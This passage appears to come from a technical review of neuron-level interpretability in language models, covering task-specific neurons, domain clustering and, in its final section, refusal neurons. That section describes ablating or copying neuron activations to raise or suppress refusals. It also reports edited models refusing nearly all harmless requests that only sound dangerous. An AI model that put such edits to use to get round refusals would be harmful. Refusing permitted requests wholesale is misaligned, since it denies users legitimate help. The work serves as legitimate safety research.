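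Another method may therefore find the same few strongest neurons for a task, but it probably won't reproduce a list of several thousand, so interpreting individual neurons in Li and Subramani's circuits is risky. Ablating either of two different sets can specifically impair the same task if the sets interrupt the same computation at different points, or if each contains enough of the neurons that write out the task's answers.

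### Legal reasoning and six other benchmarks

A June 2026 study of legal reasoning ran a similar comparison on seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. It used three legal benchmarks and one each for mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation. Its "neurons" include units in the attention blocks as well as the MLPs.

Suppressing the top 0.5% of a task's neurons made accuracy on that task collapse, while suppressing the same number of random neurons did not. Accuracy on the other tasks was largely unaffected in three models but fell in the other four. In those four, when the researchers excluded the neurons that were influential on all seven tasks, suppressing the rest hurt mainly the task they came from. The study concludes that every model contains task-specific neurons.

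However, removing neurons shared by all seven tasks is a lenient filter. A neuron that produces option letters would not be expected to score highly on translation, so it would not be removed even if it mattered for every multiple-choice benchmark. NeuronLLM, by contrast, removed neurons shared between tasks that all had the same answer format.

Other results suggest that the form of the answer plays a part. When the researchers suppressed the top 1% of neurons, performance fell to nearly zero on every task. One of these was the physical common-sense benchmark from *PIQA* (2019), which offers only two options, so a score near zero suggests that the models had stopped producing valid answers. (The study itself attributes the collapse to suppressing too many generally important neurons.)

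When the researchers suppressed only the top 0.3% of neurons, the damage was task-specific without filtering in seven combinations of model and task. Three of the seven involved translation, whose answers look least like those of the other tasks.

The three legal benchmarks shared relatively many neurons, and suppressing one benchmark's neurons tended to reduce performance slightly on the other two. The study interprets this as a sign of legal neurons that work across jurisdictions. But in four models, the legal neurons also overlapped substantially with those for medicine and physical common sense. Law and physical common sense require very different knowledge, so the neurons they share more likely serve general reading and reasoning, or the choice between listed answers. In GPT-OSS-20B, the legal neurons overlapped mainly with those for medicine and mathematics, which fits general reasoning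 somewhat better than a shared answer format.

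## Forty-six tasks in four domains: language, formal, physical and social reasoning

In the human brain, different networks support language, formal reasoning (such as mathematics and code), reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about other people's minds. Han and colleagues tested whether the top neurons of 46 tasks fall into the same four groups in large language models. They largely do, and the neurons for formal reasoning seem to matter across different kinds of answers. The physical and social groups are less separate than the paper's averages suggest, and a shared prompt template may account for part of this.

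### Contrasting sentences with nonsense

Neuroscientists locate the brain's language network by looking for regions that respond more to sentences than to lists of invented words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to ten models, using 240 sentences and 240 lists of invented words. They selected the units whose activations differed most reliably between the two. Like LAPE, the firing-frequency score for language neurons, this method does not use the model's output. The units are entries in the vector each layer passes on, not MLP neurons.

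Zeroing 46 of these units in Gemma-2B lowered accuracy on BLiMP's grammar pairs from 81% to 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while zeroing random units made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B was more robust, losing 15 points when the top 1% of units were zeroed. With the top 1% zeroed, five models produced gibberish when asked to continue "The quick brown fox".

A model that writes gibberish will fail any test, so these results don't show that the units serve language in particular. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units cannot do any task posed in words. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) suspect that the method picks up outliers, units with activations up to 20 times those of others in the same layer. Zeroing outliers severely damages the model whatever their function,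 and a random set of units would seldom contain one. But the t-statistic used for selection weakens this objection, because it divides the difference by its variability, so large activations alone don't give a unit a high score.

The same approach gave mixed results for reasoning. To find mathematical units, AlKhamissi and colleagues contrasted hard sums with easy ones, then tested the models on four-option mathematics questions. Only three of ten models showed the expected pattern. Ablating the selected units lowered Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy from 40% to 32%, compared with 42% after random ablation. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 49% to about 39% whether the ablated units were selected or random.

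For social reasoning, they contrasted stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, and found specialised units in four models. Phi-3.5-Mini was one of the failures. Zeroing its selected units lowered its accuracy on false-belief questions from 51% to 18% but raised it on true-belief questions from 86% to 98%. Zeroing random units did almost the same. A model that always names the object's real location would get such scores, so the ablation had probably strengthened a preference for that kind of answer.

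### Circuits for grammar and for other uses of language

Hanna and colleagues started instead from ten tasks. Five test the form of language, such as subject–verb agreement, and five use language for something else, such as recalling a capital city. In five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, they found a circuit of connections between components for each task. Each circuit preserved at least 85% of the model's performance when everything outside it took its values from the other input in a minimal pair.

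The circuits overlapped little. The median Jaccard index was 0.15 between two form tasks, 0.11 between two of the other tasks, and 0.11 between a form task and one of the others. Running one task's circuit on another task divided the two groups more clearly. The circuit recovered a median of 11% of the model's performance between two form tasks and 14% between two of the others, but only 1% or 5% between the groups, depending on the direction. Repeating the analysis on single entries of the components' output vectors again showed low overlap, but separated the two groups more clearly.

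Some of the overlaps suggest that circuits in Llama 3 8B depend more on what a task requires than on the type of answer. Simple sums and a task that asks for a later year both end in a number, but their circuits did not overlap especially much. The circuits for three tasks that require keeping track of people or objects had an average overlap index of 0.27, although their answers are a name, a colour and an object. But every circuit contained all of the model's MLP blocks, so the overlaps reveal little about the neurons inside those blocks.

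### Overlap and ablation in 46 tasks

Han and colleagues compared the neurons themselves. They used eight language tasks, 20 formal tasks (arithmetic, logic and code), nine physical tasks (such as whether a rubber duck floats) and nine social tasks (such as how someone feels after losing a competition). They assigned each task to a domain based on the brain network that should support it, although many of these tasks have never been tested on people in a brain scanner.

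The six models have 24 to 123 billion parameters and come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. For each model, the researchers kept only the minimal pairs where it got both halves right, and dropped tasks where it did so on fewer than 60% of the pairs (guessing gives 25%). They scored neurons by attribution patching at the last token of the prompt, where the model starts its answer, and compared the top 0.1%.

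Two tasks from the same domain had an average Jaccard index of 12.9%, and two from different domains had 3.0%. Same-domain overlap was at least 3.5 times as high in every model. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone came close to reproducing the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78. (This index measures how well two groupings agree. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones.)

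They then ablated each task's neurons and tested the model on the other 45 tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on tasks from the same domain and 2.5 points on those from other domains. This is a harder test than the specificity gap, because the neurons never come from the task being tested.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss from own domain's neurons | Loss its neurons cause elsewhere | Loss from other domains' neurons |
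|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.01 | 1.91 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.14 | 4.22 |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 1.99 | 3.72 |

The losses are in percentage points and exclude each task's own neurons. Formal reasoning counts most in the overall average because it accounts for 190 of the 290 same-domain pairs. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers the average loss from 25.9 to 19.1 points.

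Language is the domain most separate from the others. This fits poorly with *The LLM Language Network*, which found units that were needed for everything. Five of the eight language tasks test agreement, and *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) also reports that different kinds of agreement share units. In BERT, by contrast, the neurons that Niu and colleagues found changed with the kind of word that filled the blank.

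The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Its tasks share significantly more neurons with each other than with tasks in other domains, but the ablation results are not significant in either direction (p = 0.074 and 0.146). Ablating the neurons of other social tasks reduced performance on social tasks only about twice as much as ablating those of tasks in other domains.

The specialisation is also confined to the very top of the ranking. With the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Ablating that many neurons in Qwen2.5-32B lowered performance by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them.

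### A model that fails the reasoning tasks

If the prompts or the scoring method produced these groups, the same groups should also appear in a model that cannot do the tasks. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the overlap analysis on the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters). This model got both halves right on 77% of the language pairs, but on only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social pairs.

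Same-domain overlap in GPT-2 was 2.67 times cross-domain overlap, and language accounted for most of the difference. The ratio fell to 1.57 (p = 0.05) without the language tasks, but was at least 2.70 when any other domain was left out. The researchers argue that GPT-2 can represent the meanings of words about feelings and materials, so it should have grouped the tasks too if subject matter were enough to group them.

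That argument somewhat weakens an explanation based on subject matter, but it doesn't rule out neurons that only write out answers. GPT-2 scored below the 25% expected from guessing because it usually preferred the same answer on both halves of a pair. When the answer stays the same, the activation of neuron W, which writes out the answer in the "3+4=" example, doesn't change, so its score is zero. GPT-2 would therefore show little structure whether the groups in larger models come from reasoning or from writing out the result.

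GPT-2's size is another problem. It is about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models and has 36,864 MLP neurons, so its top 0.1% is only about 37 neurons per task. Two tasks that share a single neuron then have an index of 1.4%. Overlaps this coarse are noisy, which lowers the standardised effect size (the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the values). Han and colleagues describe GPT-2's effect as an order of magnitude weaker than in any large model, but by this measure it was 0.37, compared with 0.68 or more in the others. An early checkpoint of OLMo-2-32B, one of the six models, would have as many neurons as the finished model, so it would avoid both problems if it was often wrong but gave different answers to the two halves.

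### Similar prompts

Tasks in the same domain also use similar words. To check whether this explains the groups, Han and colleagues measured how similar the tasks' prompts are in four ways and repeated the clustering with each measure. They also used regression to estimate how much more two tasks overlap when they share a domain, with prompt similarity held constant.

| Basis for grouping the tasks | Agreement with the four domains | Domain effect that remains |
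|---|---|---|
| Shared words (TF-IDF) | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Average word meaning (GloVe) | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Sentence meaning (SBERT) | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's input vectors for the tokens | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Neuron overlap | 0.78 | – |

The middle column gives the adjusted Rand index, and the last column is in standard deviations of overlap. Neuron overlap recovers the domains much better than any measure of the prompts does, and the domain effect remains significant in all four regressions.

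The SBERT result raises more doubt than the others. Before any adjustment, the domain effect was at least 0.68 standard deviations in each large model. With sentence meaning held constant, it is only 0.14. The two figures are roughly comparable, so most of the effect goes along with what the prompts are about. Not all of that is an artefact, because questions about falling objects, for example, tend to need physical reasoning, and adjusting for subject matter therefore removes some of the skill too.

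A larger gap in this control is that all four measures use only the prompts, not the answers. A sum written in digits and a Python loop look different, but both can have a number as the answer. Attribution patching discounts neurons that promote numbers in general but not neurons that promote particular numbers, which arithmetic and code tasks could share. Comparing the tasks by their correct answers, for example by averaging the output vectors of the answer tokens, would show whether the answers also group into the four domains.

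### Arithmetic in digits and in words

The formal tasks offer a partial test of this. Four of the arithmetic tasks come in two versions, one in digits ("132 - 129 =") and one in words ("one hundred and sixteen plus six hundred and ninety-five equals"), and the answer is in the same form as the question. Han and colleagues report that arithmetic problems in different formats use the same neurons, but they show the overlaps between individual tasks only in a diagram with rescaled values. The nearest published figure is De Varda and colleagues' index of 0.145 between numerals and English words, for the top 1% of neurons in mostly different models.

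The ablation averages allow a rough inference about answer formats. About nine of the 20 formal tasks call for digits, four for number words, and seven for other answers, such as a word, a formula, or "yes" or "no". The tasks form 380 ordered pairs, in which one task is the source of the neurons and the other is the test. Only 126 of these pairs share an answer type, even if the last seven tasks count as one type.

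The average loss of 32.0 points adds up to 12,160 points over all 380 combinations. If the neurons mattered only for one type of answer, the 126 combinations with matching answer types would have to account for the whole loss, about 97 points each on average, which is hardly possible. Even if those lost 50 points each, the other 254 would still have to lose about 23 each on average. So the neurons behind formal tasks almost certainly affect tasks whose answers look different.

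That makes a pure format explanation very unlikely, but the neurons may still carry a finished result. A neuron might represent "seven" in a way that helps the model produce either "7" or the word. If digits and number words count as one type, the matching combinations would need to lose 61 points each to account for the whole loss, which is a lot but possible. Measuring the loss on logic tasks after ablating each arithmetic task's neurons would settle this, because most logic answers contain no number.

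### A template shared by ten tasks

The physical tasks have the opposite problem, because their answers differ but their prompts have a similar structure. Seven of the nine give two labelled examples before the question. In one, the examples say that wet peat moss "absorbs" light and a window pane "reflects" it, and the model must label a piece of charcoal. The labels change from task to task ("floats" or "sinks", "melt" or "freeze"), so neurons that produce one particular word cannot explain why these tasks overlap.

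But a model could solve all seven tasks by judging which example the new case resembles and copying that example's label. A neuron that signals "use the second label" would then score highly on every task, whether it was about light, heat or water. The neuron would be part of a real computation, but not one specific to physical reasoning.

Three of the social tasks, on emotions and norms, also use two labelled examples. If some of the neurons serve the template, ablating physical neurons should hurt these social tasks, and the other way round. The paper gives no figure for the damage between these two domains, but its averages constrain it. Multiplying each domain's losses (caused and suffered) by the number of task pairs it forms with other domains gives these totals:

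- Physical: $9 \times 37 \times (4.14 + 4.22) \approx 2784$
- Social: $9 \times 37 \times (1.99 + 3.72) \approx 1901$
- Formal: $20 \times 26 \times (3.01 + 1.91) \approx 2558$
- Language: $8 \times 38 \times (0.46 + 0.38) \approx 255$

Let $D_{PS}$ be the total damage between physical and social tasks in both directions, and $D_{FL}$ the total between formal and language tasks. Adding the first two totals and subtracting the last two cancels every other combination:

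$$2D_{PS} - 2D_{FL} = 2784 + 1901 - 2558 - 255 = 1872$$

so $D_{PS} = D_{FL} + 936$. Unless ablation improves accuracy on average between some of the domains, $D_{FL}$ lies between 0 and 255. There are 162 ordered pairs of a physical and a social task, which puts the average loss between 5.8 and 7.4 points.

That loss is well over twice the cross-domain average of 2.5 points and not far below the 7.9 points that social tasks lose from one another's neurons. Physical and social reasoning are therefore much less distinct than the headline comparison suggests.

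It is harder to tell whether the template is responsible. In 42 of the 162 ordered pairs, both tasks have labelled examples. If the other 120 pairs lost the usual 2.5 points, those 42 would have lost 15 to 21 points each, about as much as physical tasks lose from one another. A shared template would produce this pattern. But the other 120 may well have lost more than 2.5 points, since both domains draw on everyday knowledge and describe situations in prose. One could check by ablating physical neurons and comparing the losses on two emotion tasks, one with labelled examples and one without.

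The template might also help explain why physical reasoning looks more unified than social reasoning. Both tasks use it in 21 of the 36 pairs of physical tasks, but in only three of the 36 pairs of social tasks.

Some minimal pairs leave the reasoning unchanged. In three of the four logic tasks, the two halves of a pair differ only in whether the question is "Which is right?" or "Which is wrong?" The two physical tasks without labelled examples are similar, for instance asking which object is easier or harder to stack. A neuron that only computes which conclusion follows, or which object stacks better, is equally active on both halves and scores zero. The top scorers on these tasks must respond to the question's wording, or combine it with a conclusion reached elsewhere. Calling them "logic neurons" would therefore be misleading, even though they may be essential for answering correctly.

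### What the type of ablation changes

The losses reported so far come from counterfactual ablation. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment with mean and zero ablation in Qwen2.5-32B. The table shows the points lost on other tasks in the same domain, with the loss on tasks from other domains in brackets.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 (0.4) | 6.2 (0.6) | 8.5 (0.7) |
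| Formal | 32.9 (2.7) | 8.0 (0.6) | 6.2 (0.7) |
| Physical | 14.9 (3.6) | 1.8 (0.6) | 3.7 (0.6) |
| Social | 5.6 (1.5) | 1.9 (0.6) | 1.5 (0.6) |

The domains stay separate with all three methods, but the amount of damage depends on the method. Physical tasks lose 14.9 points when the neurons receive values that favour the wrong answer, and only 1.8 when they are held at their average.

Counterfactual ablation shows how far the neurons can push the model towards the other answer, while mean ablation shows how much the model depends on the information they normally carry. For physical reasoning, the model apparently also gets most of that information from elsewhere. Redundant neurons would produce this result whether they write out a decision or help to make it. Either way, the average loss of 25.9 points overstates how much the models depend on these neurons.

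Scoring neurons at the last token of the prompt, when the model has already read the whole question, makes neurons that act late in the process more likely to turn up. The top neurons for the three reasoning domains are concentrated in the model's middle and late layers, and only language has a substantial number in the early layers. Neurons that process "rubber duck" where the phrase occurs, as Yona and colleagues' entity neurons do with names, could not appear among the top neurons for any domain. Scoring neurons at the word that differs between the two halves would show whether the four domains are already distinct there.

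## Refusal neurons: refusal wording and recognition of harm

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise the harm and then produce a refusal. Attribution scores for refusal usually measure only the second step, because researchers compute them from words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry". A July 2026 study tried to tie the score to harm by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. Deleting the units the study selected made models refuse far more harmful requests, but the models also refused many harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

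The unit in this study is a row of a weight matrix, not the activation of an MLP neuron. Each MLP neuron in these models has two key vectors, which are rows of two different matrices, and setting either row to zero makes the neuron's activation zero. About two thirds of the 1,376,256 rows in LLaMA-3.1-8B are key vectors. Each of the other rows produces one entry of a vector inside an attention block or of an MLP block's output.

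### Stable rankings of the wrong rows

The researchers first tested whether various scores find the rows that a model needs for ordinary text. They ranked all of a model's rows, deleted the lowest 30%, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles, then did the same with the highest 30%. If a ranking is good, deleting the lowest rows should do little damage and deleting the highest should do a lot. They also checked how much each ranking changed when they computed it from 128 text samples instead of 8.

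These are the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, which had a perplexity of 10.6 before any deletion. Wanda is a pruning method that multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its input. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is the technique CRANE used for language neurons.

| Ranking | Rank correlation, 8 and 128 samples | Perplexity, lowest 30% deleted | Perplexity, highest 30% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
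| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1.4 million |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8.3 million |
| Random | – | 762,286 | 645,432 |

The two most repeatable rankings were among the worst. A model that gave equal probability to each of its roughly 128,000 tokens would have a perplexity of about 128,000, so deleting the rows that mean activation ranked as unimportant ruined the model's predictions. Mean activation gives a stable ranking because a row's average hardly depends on the choice of text, but it doesn't measure what the row contributes to the output.

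*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, lists stability as one criterion for judging findings. This is reasonable, but mean activation would probably meet it easily.

The contrast is less sharp when fewer rows are deleted. In Gemma-3-12B, deleting the 10% of rows ranked lowest by Wanda or mean activation left perplexity unchanged at 19.0, so both methods ranked those rows correctly. Deleting the lowest 10% by integrated gradients raised perplexity to 57.

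LRP also did less well than it appears to in the table. Deleting the rows it chose raised perplexity to 830, while deleting a layer-matched random set raised it to only 459. LRP's advantage over unrestricted random deletion therefore came from choosing the right layers. Integrated gradients did choose better rows within layers, with a perplexity of 98 compared with 1,301 for its layer-matched control.

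### A score for the first word of a refusal

For refusal, the researchers replaced the target with a margin between two sets of opening tokens:

$$m(x) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t\in R} z_t(x) - \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t\in H} z_t(x)$$

Here $z_t(x)$ is the logit of token $t$ at the end of prompt $x$. The set $R$ contains the first tokens of phrases such as "I must decline" and "Unfortunately", and $H$ contains those of phrases such as "Sure" and "Absolutely". (The paper's main text uses the highest logit in each set instead of the average.)

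LRP or integrated gradients then gives each row a signed score for its effect on the margin. A negative score means that the row pushes the model towards "Sure". The researchers ranked the rows in each layer by the average strength of this push, once on harmful prompts and once on matched harmless ones, and subtracted:

$$C_i = r_i^{\text{harmful}} - r_i^{\text{harmless}}$$

The ranks run from 0 to 1. A row that promotes "Sure" equally on all prompts has the same rank on harmful and harmless ones, so its $C$ is zero. A row at the 95th percentile on harmful prompts and the 40th on harmless ones has a $C$ of 0.55. The researchers subtracted a penalty for rows that matter for ordinary text, then deleted the highest-scoring rows, usually between 0.5% and 10% of all rows.

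The scores are thus based on the wording of the reply, and only the comparison between prompts connects them to harm. But the prompts differ in topic as well as harm. They come from *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024), which paraphrased ordinary instructions to involve hate speech, crime planning, sexual content, health consultations or legal opinions. The original instruction is the harmless half of each pair.

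Asking for a legal opinion or health advice is usually harmless. Lee and colleagues wanted to control which topics a model answers, and they suggest, for example, a health assistant that refuses questions on any other topic. For these two topics, a row with a high $C$ could easily be one that responds to law or medicine.

### Why deletion produces refusal

The deleted rows push the model towards compliance, so they are close to the opposite of refusal neurons. Without them, the model refuses harmful prompts and still seldom refuses the matched harmless ones. The rows that distinguish the two kinds of prompt, and those that write "Unfortunately", must therefore be among the remaining rows. Deletion can show that a model can tell the prompts apart, but it doesn't identify the neurons that do so.

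The table shows the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B with rows chosen by LRP. Before the deletion, the model refused 49% of the hate prompts and 2% of the legal ones, and it solved 51% of the GSM8K mathematics problems.

| Topic | Rows deleted | Harmful prompts refused | Same, layer-matched random rows | Matched harmless prompts refused | GSM8K accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 2% | 81% | 27% | 0.4% | 29% |
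| Crime | 2% | 93% | 26% | 0.8% | 19% |
| Sexual content | 1% | 50% | 4% | 0.8% | 23% |
| Health | 10% | 77% | 0.3% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Legal opinions | 10% | 56% | 0.5% | 4.2% | 0% |

The layer-matched control shows convincingly that it matters which rows the researchers delete, not just which layers they delete from. The gap is between 46 and 77 percentage points for every topic. But the control provides little evidence about whether the neurons recognize harm, because format neurons pass it too.

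Making the model refuse questions on health and law also lowered its MMLU accuracy from 68% to 23%, which is no better than guessing. Integrated gradients did less damage on legal opinions, producing 54% refusals by deleting 1% of the rows, although GSM8K accuracy still fell to 6%. This result also suggests that the method can make a model refuse a harmless topic. Running the whole procedure on cooking questions would be a good control, because refusals there would clearly show that the score responds to topic.

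The refusal rates are probably somewhat inflated because the researchers tried 36 settings for each topic and reported the one with the most refusals of harmful prompts, subject to limits on refusals of harmless prompts and on perplexity.

### Harmful prompts and prompts that only look harmful

The researchers also used two outside tests, SorryBench (450 harmful requests in 45 categories) and OR-Bench-Hard (1,000 harmless requests that look harmful). LLaMA-3.1-8B originally refused about 30% of the SorryBench requests. It refused 94% after the LRP deletions for hate and 86% after those for crime. The researchers regard this transfer to 45 unseen categories as their main evidence that the models learned more than refusal-sounding openings.

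That description is probably too generous. The unedited LLaMA-3.2-1B refuses 54% of SorryBench requests in the results row for hate but 20% in the row for health, so the rows must use different questions, presumably those on each row's topic. The test requests would then be new but cover the same kinds of harm.

Random deletion also did surprisingly well on SorryBench, with refusal rates of 78% for hate and 84% for crime. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the LRP deletion for crime raised refusals on the original test from 29% to 81% but left them at 72% on SorryBench.

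The OR-Bench-Hard results are stronger evidence against the idea that the edits improve recognition of harm. LLaMA-3.1-8B originally refused about 30% of these harmless requests. After the crime deletion it refused 88%, slightly above its refusal rate on the SorryBench crime requests. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate rose from 60% to 99% or 100% after the LRP deletions for hate, crime and sexual content. The edited models respond differently to dangerous-sounding requests and ordinary instructions, but they hardly distinguish requests that are dangerous from those that only sound dangerous, so they seem to be following a surface pattern in the prompt.

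### Many sets of rows that work

LRP and integrated gradients produced similar refusal rates from largely different rows. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the rates were 82% and 84% for hate, and 91% and 84% for crime. The two methods' top 1% of rows had a Jaccard index of 0.03 to 0.06 across all models and topics, compared with about 0.005 by chance. This is even less agreement than Li and Subramani found between methods on ordinary tasks.

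LRP and integrated gradients may interrupt the same process at different points. For hate speech in LLaMA-3.1-8B, 44% of LRP's top rows are in the last third of the layers, while 40% of those from integrated gradients are in the first third. Deleting the early rows affected harmless prompts more. For crime, the model refused 8% of the matched harmless prompts after the rows from integrated gradients were deleted, compared with 0.8% for LRP.

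It would therefore be wrong to call either set "the refusal neurons" of the model. The researchers state that their tests address sufficiency and specificity but not necessity. Deleting either set is enough to produce refusals, while deleting random rows from the same layers is not. But the model may not depend on that set to determine how it replies, since deleting many other sets would also produce refusals.

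Overlap between topics is better evidence that the score depends on more than wording. In Qwen3-8B, LRP's top rows had a Jaccard index of 0.445 between hate and crime and 0.287 between health and law, but no more than 0.13 when either of the first two topics was paired with either of the last two. The refusal margin uses the same opening words for every topic, so a score that depended only on those words should have selected much the same rows each time. The prompt's content therefore affects which rows are selected, but these results don't show whether harm or subject matter is responsible, because hate and crime differ from requests for advice in both.

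### Neurons for the stock phrase

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, give a clear example of refusal neurons that control wording. Their target was also a margin between refusal tokens and compliant ones. They scored each MLP neuron in Qwen3-4B by multiplying its direct effect on this margin by the change in its activation when they scrambled letters in a harmful keyword, then kept the top 50.

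These neurons pass the usual tests. Of the 50 neurons found with one random half of the prompts, 47 were also found with the other half. Ablating them reduced the margin by 64%, while ablating random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. Copying their activations from harmful prompts into six harmless ones made the model refuse all six.

But when Liu and colleagues read the model's replies to 520 harmful requests after ablation, they found only three that complied, all with disclaimers. In 57% of cases, the model still objected but replaced its stock refusal ("I'm unable to assist with that request") with a warning that the act was illegal or unethical. In a smaller test in the same paper, they counted 12 of 14 refusals as turning into compliance, perhaps because they treated any reply without the stock phrase as compliant.

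The choice of target mattered as well. With an entirely different refusal token, only 30% of the selected neurons were the same.

This raises a doubt about the July study, which used a small classifier to decide whether a reply was a refusal. If LLaMA-3.1-8B originally answered some hateful prompts with warnings that the classifier did not count as refusals, part of the rise from 49% to 81% could be a switch to stock refusals. The researchers acknowledge that both their score and their classifier are sensitive to refusal phrases.

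### Where a model represents harm

Other work suggests that models' internal states represent harm and refusal largely separately. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compares the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in GPT-OSS with the direction associated with refusal. Their cosine similarity is 0.16, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds the harm signal in the middle layers of a multilingual model. It also finds that a much larger change accompanies refusal, and that this change comes later and in a nearly unrelated direction.

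*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates can't show whether an intervention changed the model's representation of harm or only how the model uses it. To distinguish these, one could ablate the selected neurons and ask the model to label each request as harmful or harmless. Ablating neurons that only produce refusals should have little effect on the labels.

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, look for the two steps in different components. They compare prompts that differ in one word, such as how to make a "bomb" or a "model", and find attention heads that attend more to the harmful word. They select MLP neurons by how strongly each one writes in the direction that separates the model's refusals from its helpful replies. These "safety neurons" are defined by the response, like those in the other two studies.

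An MLP neuron can respond to "bomb" at that word's position, just as Yona and colleagues' entity neurons respond to names, and attention can then carry the signal to the end of the prompt. So Chu and colleagues' claim that MLP neurons could not detect the harmful word, because each works on a single position and can't compare words, seems too strong.
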